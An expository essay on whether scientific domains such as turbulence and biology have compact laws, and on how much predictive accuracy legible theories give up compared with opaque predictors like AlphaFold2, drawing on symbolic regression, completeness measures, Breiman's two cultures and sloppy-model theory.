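# Scientific domains that may have no compact law, and the accuracy cost of legible theories

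## What a compact law is and how its accuracy cost is measured

A compact law is a short statement of how some part of the world behaves, with few adjustable numbers, or parameters. Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², has one, the constant G, which physicists must measure. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's neural network for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, has about 93 million. Its predictions often come close to the accuracy of laboratory experiments, but Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, calls the source of that accuracy largely opaque.

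The contrast matters for proposals to build AI that does science through theories people can read. One such proposal is the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a system designed to explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. If the domains people most care about have no readable theories, or only ones that predict much worse than networks like AlphaFold2, then an AI that must work through such theories may be too inaccurate to compete with one that doesn't have to.

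### Rules, shortcuts and effective theories

A governing rule describes how a system's parts behave from moment to moment. A shortcut gives a prediction with far less computation than following the rule step by step. For a single planet orbiting the sun, Newton's law is the rule, and the geometry of the ellipse provides a shortcut. An astronomer can use it to work out where the planet will be in a thousand years without computing the positions in between.

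Fluids have a compact law but no shortcut for working out what it predicts. The Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's laws of motion to a flowing liquid or gas, take up two lines and need only the fluid's density and viscosity. Turbulent flow is hard to simulate from them because it contains eddies of many sizes, and a faithful simulation has to track even the smallest. The range of sizes grows with the Reynolds number (Re), the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the flow. *A formal log(Re)-cost framework for the engineering turbulence problem* (Li, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed for a full simulation grows as Re to the power 2.91, so doubling the Reynolds number multiplies the work by about 7.5. *Detailed assessment of calculating drag force with quantum computers* (2024) gives nearly the same exponent, 3, and a limit for supercomputers of around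 Re = ten thousand. Industrial problems can reach a billion, which would take roughly 350 trillion times as much computation as ten thousand if the exponent is 2.91.

Engineers therefore approximate part of the flow. If they compute the larger eddies and model the small ones, the exponent falls to 2.72, and if they also model the layer of fluid next to solid surfaces, it falls to about 1.14. The common method that needs the least computation calculates only the average flow and represents all the turbulence by a formula with a few fitted constants. The computation it needs grows only with the logarithm of the Reynolds number. It also loses accuracy, particularly where the flow breaks away from a surface. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a universal relation between the average flow and the turbulence in it, which means that the right formula for one flow is somewhat wrong for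 another.

Turbulence has some regularities at a coarser scale. Close to a wall, the average speed of the fluid rises with the logarithm of the distance from the wall, and this "law of the wall" holds across many flows whose eddies differ in every detail. It is an effective theory, meaning a simpler theory that holds at a coarser scale and leaves out most of the microscopic detail. A compact law can be a rule, a shortcut or an effective theory, provided it is short. A domain can therefore have a compact rule but no compact shortcut, and a good deal of disagreement about whether a domain has a compact law comes from people who have different kinds of law in mind.

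A shortcut does not have to be compact. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper, proposes that AlphaFold2 is a "better-reduced" description of protein folding than the best physical theories because, once trained, it produces a structure in seconds or minutes, with far fewer calculations than a simulation of the moving atoms. The comparison slightly favors AlphaFold2, since a simulation also yields the path by which the protein folds, while AlphaFold2 predicts only the final structure. But AlphaFold2 is clearly a shortcut to that structure, even though nobody could write the network on one line.

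### Legible theories and opaque predictors

A legible theory is one that a trained person can read, reason with and criticise. An opaque predictor is a model, usually a large neural network, whose workings nobody can read as a theory, although anyone can test its predictions.

A theory can be legible without containing an equation, as in "The heart is a pump that drives blood round a closed circuit." A formula can also be short and still convey nothing. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, searched by computer for the energy function that might have driven the rapid expansion of the very early universe, and the top-ranked formula was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))). It has six symbols and behaves well over the range that matters, but Desmond thinks it unlikely to come from any sensible theory of particle physics. Both examples count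 against equating legible theories with equations, which *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022), a review of methods for finding formulas in data, comes close to doing when it calls learnable models interpretable if people can express them as mathematical equations.

Legibility also depends on the reader. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, gives the example of the dilogarithm, a special function that looks commonplace to a particle physicist but very strange to someone who studies fluids. Most of the quantitative work uses length as a proxy for legibility because length is easier to measure, so its results apply to legible theories only to the extent that shorter theories are more legible.

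### Searching for short formulas

Symbolic regression is an automated search for a formula that fits data. In ordinary regression, a scientist chooses the form of the equation, such as a straight line, and the computer fits the numbers in it. Symbolic regression also searches over the form, combining variables, constants, and operators such as addition, multiplication and powers, all supplied by the user. PySR, the open-source program that Cranmer describes, stores each candidate formula as a tree with these building blocks as nodes, and starts from a random population of formulas. It draws a few at random, selects one with a preference for the best, and copies it with a small change, such as replacing a plus sign with a times sign. At other times it swaps branches between two formulas. It then simplifies the new formulas, tunes their constants and repeats the process. The traditional score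 for a formula is its prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the number of nodes. PySR adjusts the penalty as it runs so that the search continues to cover formulas of every length. Scientists have long searched for formulas by hand, and Cranmer counts Kepler's third law and Planck's radiation law among the results.

The search returns the most accurate formula it finds at each length. Suppose these formulas have 5, 7, 9 and 15 nodes, with errors of 10, 3, 4 and 2.9. The 9-node formula is excluded because the 7-node one is both shorter and more accurate. The other three form the Pareto front, the set of models for which no simpler model is as accurate. The front doesn't determine which of them to use. Many scientists would take the 7-node formula, at the "knee" of the front, beyond which extra length improves accuracy only slightly. But the choice may depend on whether the formula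 is meant for prediction or for reading. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator*, a 2026 paper on the light that hydrogen absorbs between galaxies, uses the most accurate formula to make predictions and prints the knee formula in its tables.

Desmond objects to this procedure because the front depends on how one defines error and length, and those definitions are largely arbitrary. Both points affect any attempt to say how much accuracy short theories lose. He proposes measuring error and length in units of information. The best formula then minimises the length of a message containing the formula plus any corrections a recipient would need to rebuild the data.

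The other objection is that the search may miss an accurate short formula. Desmond and his collaborators gave 100,000 noiseless points from the standard bell curve to five leading programs and to their own method, which tries every possible formula up to a set length. The exhaustive method found the curve with 7 nodes. Operon found an equivalent but longer form with 11, and the other four programs, including PySR, returned only approximations. Anyone relying on those four would have concluded that a short formula loses some accuracy on this problem, when the true accuracy cost was zero. Exhaustive search is practical only up to about 10 nodes, because the work grows exponentially with formula length.

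Good data matter as much as a good search. Using 32 measurements of how fast the universe has expanded, Desmond found 38 formulas that scored better than the standard Friedmann equation of cosmology. He does not take this as evidence against the equation, because the measurements cover too narrow a range to tell the candidates apart, and the scoring then favours the shortest formula. Established laws seem to hold up better in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), a benchmark study in which almost no accepted equation lost to a formula that was both more accurate and shorter. However, that test is easier for an accepted equation to pass than Desmond's, because a formula can win on his combined score by being shorter while fitting slightly worse.

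### Completeness

The accuracy cost of a legible theory is the extra prediction error from using it instead of the best available predictor. Whether that error is large depends on how much of the outcome anyone could have predicted. For example, 55% accuracy is remarkably good for predicting stock movements but useless for predicting the Earth's orbit.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. It compares the theory's error with the error of a naive guess and with the lowest error any method could achieve from the same inputs.

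completeness = (naive error − theory error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

In an invented example, the naive guess has an error of 100, the theory 40 and the best possible predictor 20. The theory removes 60 of the 80 removable units of error, so its completeness is 75%. Its error is also twice the best possible. Both descriptions are correct, so an advocate can choose the one that suits their case. Completeness also depends on the baseline. If the naive guess had an error of 1,000, the same theory would be 98% complete. If the three original numbers are averages of squared errors, taking their square roots first changes the completeness from 75% to 66%. None of these figures matters much to an engineer who needs an error below 30, which only the best predictor achieves.

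The real cases in the paper come from experimental economics, where the theories are short and the data plentiful. In one, 179 students stated what sure payment they would consider equal in value to each of 50 lotteries. The naive guess, the lottery's average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a model with four adjustable numbers in which people misjudge probabilities and may value gains and losses differently, reduced the error by 35%, to 67.38. Because different people give different answers to the same lottery, the best achievable error was 65.58. Prospect theory is therefore 95% complete on these data, and no other formula with the same inputs could do much better.

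In the second case, the published theories had low completeness. People typed strings of eight coin flips, trying to look random, and the task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. The better of two published theories lowered the error from 0.25 to 0.2492. That is less than 0.4% of the way to perfect prediction, but perfect prediction is an unreasonable standard for strings meant to look random. The best achievable error was 0.2441, so the theory was 14% complete. Fudenberg and colleagues got 59% of the achievable improvement with a table of eight rows, which based its predictions only on the number of heads in the first seven flips. Low completeness can therefore mean that nobody has yet written down the right short theory, rather than that none exists.

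A model can score high on completeness simply because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a check for this called restrictiveness, which measures how badly a model fits randomly generated patterns. A score of 0 means that the model can match any pattern, and a score of 1 means that it does no better than a crude baseline. Prospect theory scores 0.28 on two-outcome lotteries, so some of its 95% completeness may come from its four adjustable parameters rather than from insight into how people choose.

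### Estimating the best achievable error

All of this depends on the last term in the formula, which nobody observes directly. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated it with a lookup table. They recorded the average outcome for each distinct input in one part of the data, then used those averages to predict the rest. Given enough repetitions of every input, no method that uses the same inputs can predict more accurately. The coin-flip data suited this approach well because there were only 128 possible openings and well over a hundred strings for each.

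The method fails when there are too few data. On a random tenth of the coin-flip strings, the table's error was 0.2592, worse than guessing, and the completeness formula returns a negative number. A poor benchmark can also make a theory look more complete than it is, which is more dangerous because the result looks normal. On 30% of the data, the table's error was 0.2479, and against that benchmark the theory that was 14% complete would appear to be 38% complete.

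Lookup tables do not work for proteins or weather, where almost every input is new. Liang explains that the usual substitute is to train a flexible machine-learning model and treat its error as the best achievable. This works on the lottery and coin-flip data, where an ensemble of decision trees came within a fraction of a percent of the table. On other data, a later model, or the same one trained on more data, may do better. Completeness figures from such comparisons are therefore upper limits, apart from sampling error, and they tend to fall as predictors improve.

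### In and out of distribution

These error figures come from in-distribution test data, meaning data that the model had not seen but that came from the same source as its training data. Out-of-distribution data differ from the training data in range, conditions or kind. Liang treats performance on such data as a separate property, since a theory that is less accurate than a neural network in distribution may still be more accurate out of distribution. How often that happens is an empirical question.

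In an example from turbulence, Li and colleagues trained a neural network to correct a low-compute averaged model for flow over a row of hills, at a Reynolds number of 5,600. One version was fitted to the data without constraints, and the other had to satisfy the law of the wall. At 5,600, both improved on the uncorrected model by similar amounts, so a completeness score there would have rated them about equal. The team then ran both at higher Reynolds numbers, up to 37,000. The unconstrained version predicted an unrealistically short region of detached flow behind the hill, and its error grew with each increase in Reynolds number, though it stayed below that of the uncorrected model. The constrained version's error hardly changed.

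## The case for putting prediction first

Completeness and accuracy cost are both based on how well a theory predicts. Many scientists would object that prediction is only part of what theories are for. The case for putting prediction first usually mixes three claims. The first is that prediction is a legitimate goal, so a reliable flood forecast is worth having even if nobody can explain how the model produces it. The second is that predicting new data accurately is the best test of whether someone knows how a system works. The third, and most radical, is that scientists with enough data no longer need theories. A person can accept the second claim and still want theories, as the statistician Leo Breiman did.

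### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outcomes, and divided statisticians into two cultures by how they treat the inside of the box. The data modelling culture, which he estimated at 98% of statisticians, assumes a form for what happens inside, such as a straight-line relation plus random noise, then estimates the parameters from data and tests whether the model fits acceptably. The algorithmic culture treats the inside as unknown and looks for any procedure, such as a neural network, that predicts outcomes well in new cases.

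Breiman's main objection to data models is that conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, and describe nature's only if the two are alike. His example is a study of sex discrimination in university salaries, which used a linear equation to relate salary to gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender term was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. But the significance test assumes that the linear equation is right. If the relationship between pay and number of publications is curved, and men and women publish different amounts, a linear model can wrongly attribute part of the effect of publications to gender.

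The usual checks may not catch such errors. When Breiman simulated a seven-variable problem with a known amount of curvature, standard tests did not reject the linear model until the curvature was extreme. Incompatible models can also pass the same checks, so two researchers could each fit a good equation and disagree about which variables matter. There are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 variables out of 30, and many of these sets typically give equations with errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

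Testing on new data at least ranks the candidate models. It can also show that a readable model has missed a real pattern, if a black box predicts much better from the same inputs. A large gap in accuracy suggests that people reading the theory are learning something false or incomplete, which they are more likely to believe because the theory is clear.

Breiman compared single decision trees with random forests on ten data sets to show how much less accurate a readable model could be. A decision tree is a series of questions that anyone can follow. He once presented one to a group of Colorado judges to explain delays in criminal trials, and a judge recognised the district that was "dragging their feet". A random forest combines the votes of many trees, each grown with some randomness. The forest made fewer than half as many errors as the single tree on five of the ten data sets. It cut the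 error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% in predicting diabetes. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. The comparison covers only one kind of readable model, on tasks where nobody had proposed a compact law.

The Rashomon effect applies to opaque predictors too. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. Anyone who studied one of these networks to find nature's mechanism would have needed a reason to prefer it to the other 31. Breiman advised pursuing accuracy first and then trying to understand why the predictor works.

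### The end of theory

Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira took a similar view of language in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They contrasted the short equations of physics with an incomplete grammar of English that runs to over 1,700 pages. Speech recognition and machine translation had instead advanced by learning from huge collections of existing transcripts and translations. They concluded that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less data. These models are simple in their method, such as counting how often one word follows another, but the resulting table can have billions of entries, so it isn't a compact law.

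Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, went much further in *The End of Theory* (2008). He claimed that "correlation is enough" and that the flood of data was making the scientific method obsolete. He quoted Norvig as saying that people can increasingly succeed without models, but Norvig later denied saying it and added that he disagreed. Unlike Anderson, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira still saw a need for models. They wanted to replace elegant theories with large statistical models, and somebody still has to choose what such a model takes as input and what it predicts.

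A better argument for leaving theory out comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. His "bitter lesson", as Manyika (2026) summarises it in *Introductory Notes*, is that building human knowledge into AI helps at first but holds back progress later. On this view, an AI that starts from current scientific theories is less likely to discover that they are wrong.

However, some of the best-known successes of prediction relied on theory. Breiman detected chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of the fragments a molecule breaks into. Standard statistical methods were hard to adapt to the problem, so he used a decision tree, which was 95% accurate. The tree could draw on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that were designed using knowledge of how chlorine shows up in a spectrum. AlphaFold2's design also included evolutionary and physical constraints.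 Both cases count against Anderson, because they show that an opaque predictor can still depend on a good deal of theory. They don't refute Sutton, whose lesson concerns the long run.

### Hassabis on learnable patterns

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he conjectured that any pattern found in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modeled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on an ordinary computer, not a quantum one.

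Demis Hassabis gave his reasons in a 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He argues that most natural things have survived some process of selection, which he calls "survival of the stablest". Living things evolve, weathering shapes mountains, and planets settle into lasting orbits. What survives isn't random, so it should have a pattern that a neural network can learn and use to narrow the search for an answer. A typical protein, for example, has roughly 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, far too many to check one by one, yet proteins fold in milliseconds. He infers that something in the physics guides the folding and that a network can learn to imitate it. He conjectures that nature has many such shortcuts, whether or not people can understand them.

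Hassabis called the conjecture deliberately provocative and suggested possible exceptions. Factorising large numbers may have no pattern to learn. Chaotic systems, where a tiny change at the start leads to an unrelated outcome, could also be difficult. In a later conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he said that "maybe in the limit" most natural systems are learnable. He also said that current methods need a huge space of possibilities, a clear objective, and enough data or a good simulator. Many scientific problems do not currently meet these conditions.

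Hassabis had compared AI to mathematics before his Nobel lecture. When he announced his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs (2021), he wrote that biology is probably too complex and messy for "a simple set of neat mathematical equations". He added that biology might prove the perfect kind of domain for AI, just as mathematics had proved the right description language for physics. In the Nobel lecture, he shortened this to the claim that AI is "potentially the perfect description language for biology".

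The argument from stability doesn't show that biology lacks compact laws. Hassabis gives planetary orbits as an example of a stable pattern, and Newton's law of gravitation describes them in one equation. If selection makes natural systems orderly, it could make them easier both for networks to learn and for people to describe. AlphaFold is good evidence that a network can find a useful shortcut in biology, but weaker evidence that no compact law exists.

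Researchers also disagree about whether learning the pattern is enough. According to Manyika, the physicist Max Tegmark has argued that a model that predicts planetary orbits with 99.9% accuracy but cannot derive Kepler's laws is a tool for engineering, not physics. If he is right, prediction can still be a legitimate goal, but accurate prediction does not amount to understanding.

### When a false model predicts better

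The statistician Galit Shmueli raised a different problem with using prediction to test knowledge. In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), she used a standard result that splits a model's expected squared error on new data into three parts.

expected error = irreducible noise + bias² + estimation variance

Irreducible noise is the best achievable error from the completeness formula. Bias is how far the model's average prediction would be from the truth if researchers repeated the study many times. Estimation variance is how much the predictions would change between repetitions because each sample is limited. A researcher who wants to explain tries to remove bias, while one who wants to predict should minimise the total error, which may mean accepting some bias in return for less variance.

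Suppose an agronomist has five plots treated with a fertiliser and five untreated ones. The fertiliser raises the average yield from 50 to 52, and yields within each group have a variance of 25. The true model estimates a separate average for each group. It has no bias and an estimation variance of 25/5 = 5, so its expected squared error on a new plot is 25 + 0 + 5 = 30. The false model ignores the fertiliser and predicts the average of all ten plots. That average is 51 in expectation, which is 1 away from the true average of either group, so the model's expected squared error is 25 + 1 + 25/10 = 28.5.

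The model in which the fertiliser does nothing predicts better, even though the fertiliser works. The true model starts to predict better at 13 plots per group, and with 50 its error is 25.5, against 26.25 for the false model. Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to truth when data are scarce and effects are small. With more data, estimation variance shrinks and bias accounts for more of the difference between models, which makes Breiman's test more reliable. The test can still fail if two inputs always rise and fall together in the data. A model that uses the wrong input then predicts as well as one that uses the right input, however large the sample, until something makes the two inputs vary separately.

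### Predictions for a changed world

David Cox, whose method for analysing survival times was among the data models that Breiman criticised, wrote in his published comment on the paper that he preferred to start from a scientific question instead of a data set. He observed that people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used fewer X-rays. Testing a model on part of the data cannot show whether a prediction like that is right, because all the data were collected under the present level of X-ray use. Cox thought such predictions became increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

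Google Flu Trends became the standard example of what can go wrong. To estimate current flu levels a week or two before the official figures came out, Google's researchers compared 50 million common search terms with official US records of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and selected 45 terms that tracked the records well. The system underestimated the first wave of the swine flu pandemic in spring 2009. Google revised it, and it then overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. David Lazer and colleagues, in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), found that official figures three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Google's system did. They suspected that changes to Google's search engine had altered what people searched for.

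The final Flu Trends model was short and easy to read, although critics often cite it as a failure of black boxes. It was a straight-line relation between the share of searches that used the chosen terms and the share of doctor visits for flu. It didn't explain why people search for flu terms, so it gave no basis for predicting when they might start doing so for other reasons. The method that beat it was hardly a theory of influenza either, since it only projected recent official figures forward. Flu Trends therefore counts against Anderson's view that correlation is enough, but much less against Breiman's, because people discovered the problem by comparing predictions with new data.

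Peter Coveney, Edward Dougherty and Roger Highfield argued in *Big Data Need Big Theory Too* (2016) that even sophisticated neural networks only fit curves to existing data, and can fail outside its range because they don't represent the structure of the system. They added that scientists need theory to decide which data to collect. The paper focused on biology and medicine, and AlphaFold has since shown that curve fitting can achieve more in biology than the paper's tone suggested. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known protein structures, which took decades of laboratory work to produce. Most biological questions have no comparable dataset, so the paper's warning about data still applies to them.

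### Does science trade accuracy for simplicity?

Some philosophers deny that scientists ever accept a less accurate theory because it is simpler, though everyone in this debate has assumed that a scientist might reasonably do so. The dispute began with David Lewis's account of laws of nature. On his account, the laws are the general statements in whichever true description of the universe best balances simplicity against strength, meaning how informative it is.

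*Laws of Nature as Results of a Trade-Off* (Linnemann and Michels, 2025) sets out two objections to Lewis. John Roberts imagines a choice between Kepler's laws alone and Kepler's laws plus the position of every planet throughout history. He argues that a scientist might doubt that there was enough evidence for the longer theory, but would not reject it for being long. James Woodward argues that simplicity matters only once a theory is accurate enough. He quotes Einstein, who wanted a theory to have as few basic elements as possible without failing to represent "a single datum of experience". If Roberts and Woodward are right, scientific practice is closer to Breiman's advice than to giving up accuracy for legibility.

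Linnemann and Michels accept that there are thresholds but think they are compatible with a trade-off. Their evidence comes from AI Feynman 2.0, a symbolic regression program. When it searched for a formula for kinetic energy, it found two that were each much more accurate than anything shorter: the school formula, ½mv², and Einstein's longer one, which also works near the speed of light. Both lie on the Pareto front, and neither is best in every respect. Linnemann and Michels therefore reject Lewis's idea of a single best balance and propose choosing the simplest theory that doesn't lose too much accuracy. How much is too much depends on the context. At 1% of the speed of light, the school formula is wrong by less than 0.01%, which hardly anyone would notice. At half the speed of light, it is about 19% too low.

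Woodward had already questioned comparisons of this kind. Statisticians penalise complicated formulas to stop them from fitting noise in a limited sample, whereas Lewis's laws summarise all the facts there are, so there is no further data they could fail to fit. Linnemann and Michels reply that scientists never have complete, error-free data. This reply works for the laws scientists use, though it departs somewhat from Lewis's subject. The kinetic energy example also leaves part of Roberts's point intact. Physicists who use ½mv² for a car still believe Einstein's more accurate formula, and they use the simpler one because they know how small the error will be.

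That knowledge is often missing when the more accurate alternative is an opaque predictor, which may not show where the simple theory breaks down. Linnemann and Michels's rule also works best when accuracy jumps at a particular formula, as it does for kinetic energy. If accuracy instead improves a little with every added term, the choice of formula depends on how much error the user can tolerate.

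## The case that simple theories usually exist

Engineers can describe how a glass of water flows with two numbers, its density and its viscosity, although the glass holds about 10²⁵ molecules. Physicists' general explanation for this kind of simplicity is that most microscopic details stop affecting observations as the observations become coarser. Some computer scientists argue separately, on statistical grounds, that when many models predict about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. If either argument applies widely, compact laws should be common and legible theories should usually lose little accuracy.

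### How details fade at coarser scales

Renormalization is a procedure for working out how a theory changes when it describes the same system in less detail. Physicists often explain it with the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each "spin" on a grid points up or down. Numbers called couplings set how strongly pairs of spins tend to line up. The physicist groups the spins into blocks, replaces each block with one spin, and shrinks the grid so that the new spins are as close together as the original ones were. The physicist then works out which couplings between the new spins would give the same large-scale patterns, and repeats the procedure.

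A single row of spins, with couplings only between neighbours, is an easy case. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.9, the correlation between spins two places apart is 0.9², or 0.81. Keeping one spin from each block of two therefore leaves a row of the same kind with a weaker coupling. After five rounds of this, the correlation between neighbours is only 0.03, so at large enough scales the spins look almost independent.

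On a two-dimensional grid, each round also creates couplings between more distant spins, so the physicist has to track many of them. Near the critical temperature, where the material is on the verge of becoming magnetic, the couplings follow a simple rule. Each doubling of scale multiplies a given combination of them, measured from its critical value, by a fixed factor.

size after n doublings = 2^(yn) × original size

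The exponent y differs between combinations. If y is −2, each doubling cuts the combination to a quarter of its size, and ten doublings cut it to 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth. If y is 1, ten doublings make the combination 1,024 times larger. Physicists call the growing combinations relevant and the shrinking ones irrelevant. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) explains that the Ising model has only two relevant combinations at its critical point, which correspond to the temperature and the external magnetic field. Very different materials can therefore share a large-scale theory. For example, the Ising model also describes density fluctuations in a fluid near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable.

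### Stiff and sloppy parameters

Renormalization works best on systems with a regular structure. A living cell is much less regular, and models of it can have dozens of adjustable parameters. But many of these models are "sloppy", meaning that their predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and very weakly on the rest.

The Fisher information matrix makes this precise. Suppose researchers use least squares to fit a model with parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on to measurements with a typical error of σ. The matrix has one entry for each pair of parameters a and b, and each entry is a sum over all the predictions yᵢ.

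g_ab = (1/σ²) Σᵢ (∂yᵢ/∂θ_a)(∂yᵢ/∂θ_b)

Each derivative is the rate at which one prediction changes when one parameter changes slightly. The matrix's eigenvectors are combinations of parameters, and the eigenvalues measure how strongly the predictions respond to each combination. A combination with a large eigenvalue is called stiff, and even a small change to it spoils the fit. A combination with a small eigenvalue is called sloppy, and it can change a great deal without any visible effect on the fit. The data determine each combination to within about one divided by the square root of its eigenvalue.

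A physicist might measure the combined signal of two radioactive substances in a sample at times 1, 2 and 3. The signal at time t is e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t), where the decay rates θ₁ and θ₂ are 1.0 and 1.1. Its derivative with respect to either rate θ is −te^(−θt).

| Time | Response to the first rate | Response to the second rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.36788 | −0.33287 |
| 2 | −0.27067 | −0.22161 |
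| 3 | −0.14936 | −0.11065 |

With σ set to 1, the diagonal entries of the matrix are the sums of the squares in each column, 0.23091 and 0.17216. The off-diagonal entry is the sum of the products across the rows, 0.19897. The eigenvalues are 0.403 and 0.00041, so one is about 985 times the other. Moving along the stiff direction raises both rates, while moving along the sloppy direction raises one and lowers the other. Movement in the sloppy direction hardly affects the signal because the two columns are nearly proportional.

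If the measurement error is 0.01, the data determine the stiff combination to within 0.016 but the sloppy one only to within about 0.5, roughly half the size of the rates. A model that gives both substances a rate of 1.048 reproduces all three values to within 0.001, so a physicist with this equipment would have no reason to use two rates.

Larger models show the same pattern. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* found sloppiness in all 17 published models it examined. Quinn and colleagues collect further cases from models of power networks, particle accelerators and the body clock. The eigenvalues typically span many orders of magnitude, each smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor.

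Part of the reason is that most models make smooth predictions. Suppose a prediction for times between −½ and ½ has a power series a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + … whose coefficients are all at most 1 in size. The terms from t¹⁰ onwards add up to at most (½)¹⁰/(1 − ½), or about 0.002. Ten numbers therefore describe the prediction to within 0.002, even if the model has a thousand parameters. This limits how varied the model's behaviour can be, but the ten coefficients are not much of a theory unless somebody can work out what they mean.

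### Diffusion and magnets

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) connected sloppiness to renormalization in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*. They took two systems that already had a good coarse theory and computed the Fisher information matrix as the observations became coarser.

In one model, particles hop along a line. Seven parameters set how often a particle stays put or jumps up to three places left or right in each time step, and all the particles start at the same site. After one step, the density at each site equals one of the parameters, so an observer can measure all seven equally well and none is sloppy. If the observer waits several steps, the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. The stiffest combination is the rate at which particles appear or disappear, followed by their average drift and then by the diffusion constant,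 which measures how quickly they spread out. These are the three numbers in the standard diffusion equation. The other four combinations affect finer features, such as the skew of the distribution, and become steadily harder to measure. This happens because, by the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random steps approaches a bell curve whatever the individual steps look like.

The other system was an Ising model on a 64 × 64 grid at its critical point, with 13 parameters for the magnetic field and the couplings between nearby spins. The team coarsened the observations by repeatedly hiding half of the remaining spins in a checkerboard pattern. The two largest eigenvalues, for temperature and field, hardly changed, while the rest shrank. In Quinn and colleagues' formula, the eigenvalue of a parameter combination with exponent −2 falls 64-fold each time the distance between visible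 spins doubles. It falls by a factor of 4 because only a quarter as many spins are visible, and by a further factor of 16 because the coupling falls fourfold and the eigenvalue depends on its square.

Both systems were already known to have coarse theories, so the calculations explain why those theories work but cannot show how many other systems have one. The calculations also suggest why scientists can often ignore what they don't know. For example, they can't work out the bond angle of a water molecule by watching particles diffuse in water, but they don't need the angle to predict how the particles will spread.

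A short coarse theory can still be hard to use, as the Navier–Stokes equations are for turbulent flow. Renormalization and sloppiness explain why a compact effective theory might exist, but that theory may be another governing rule with no shortcut to working out its predictions.

### Deriving a simple model from a complicated one

*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) describes the manifold boundary approximation method, a way to find the simple theory inside a complicated model. Each set of predictions the model could make corresponds to a point in space, and together the points form a surface, or manifold. For a sloppy model, this surface resembles a ribbon, long in the stiff directions and very thin in the sloppy ones. At its edges, some parameters reach extreme values such as zero or infinity.

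The researcher uses the Fisher information matrix to find the sloppiest combination of parameters, and a computer follows it across the ribbon to the nearest edge. The researcher sees which parameters have become extreme there and takes the same limit in the equations, which leaves a model with one fewer parameter. The researcher then refits this model to the behaviour of the original and repeats the process as long as the fit remains good enough.

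Transtrum and Qiu (2015), in *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, tried the method on a reaction in which an enzyme binds a molecule, then either releases it unchanged or converts it into a product. The full model has three rate constants, for binding, release and conversion. At the edge, the binding and release constants became infinite, but their ratio stayed finite. Taking that limit gave the Michaelis–Menten equation, a standard formula in biochemistry. Its discoverers had derived it by assuming that binding and release quickly come into balance, whereas Transtrum and Qiu got this condition from the method without assuming it.

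Their larger example is a model of how cells respond to growth hormones through the epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR), a protein on the cell surface. The original model has 48 parameters and 29 differential equations. The method cut it to 12 parameters and 6 equations that fit the same laboratory data. Each new parameter keeps a physical meaning because it is a combination of the old ones. One combines seven of them in a single fraction.

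The reduced model can still leave the mechanism uncertain. Transtrum and Qiu found that two different control circuits, one with negative feedback and one without, could produce the same rise and fall in activity after a stimulus, so nobody could tell from the curve alone which circuit had produced it. The method also needs a detailed mechanistic model, which many fields lack, and it searches for simple models only at the edges of the ribbon. Quinn and colleagues note that the natural simplification is sometimes in the middle, as when a coupling that could be positive or negative is zero.

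### When the details come back

The size of the simplest adequate model depends on what people measure. Transtrum and Qiu needed 18 parameters to reproduce the behaviour of every protein in the EGFR network, but 12 were enough for the proteins that experimenters had measured. If the model only had to predict the activity of ERK, the last protein in the chain, it needed 6 parameters for the response to two hormones and 4 for the response to one.

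Scarce data can also favour simple models. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, looked for the starting assumptions that would let an experiment teach the most. For a single flip of a possibly biased coin, the best choice is to consider only a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. More flips justify considering more kinds of coin. In general, the less data there is, the more the calculation favours models with fewer parameters. This is a good reason to use a simple theory, but a weaker reason to expect it to stay adequate as data accumulate.

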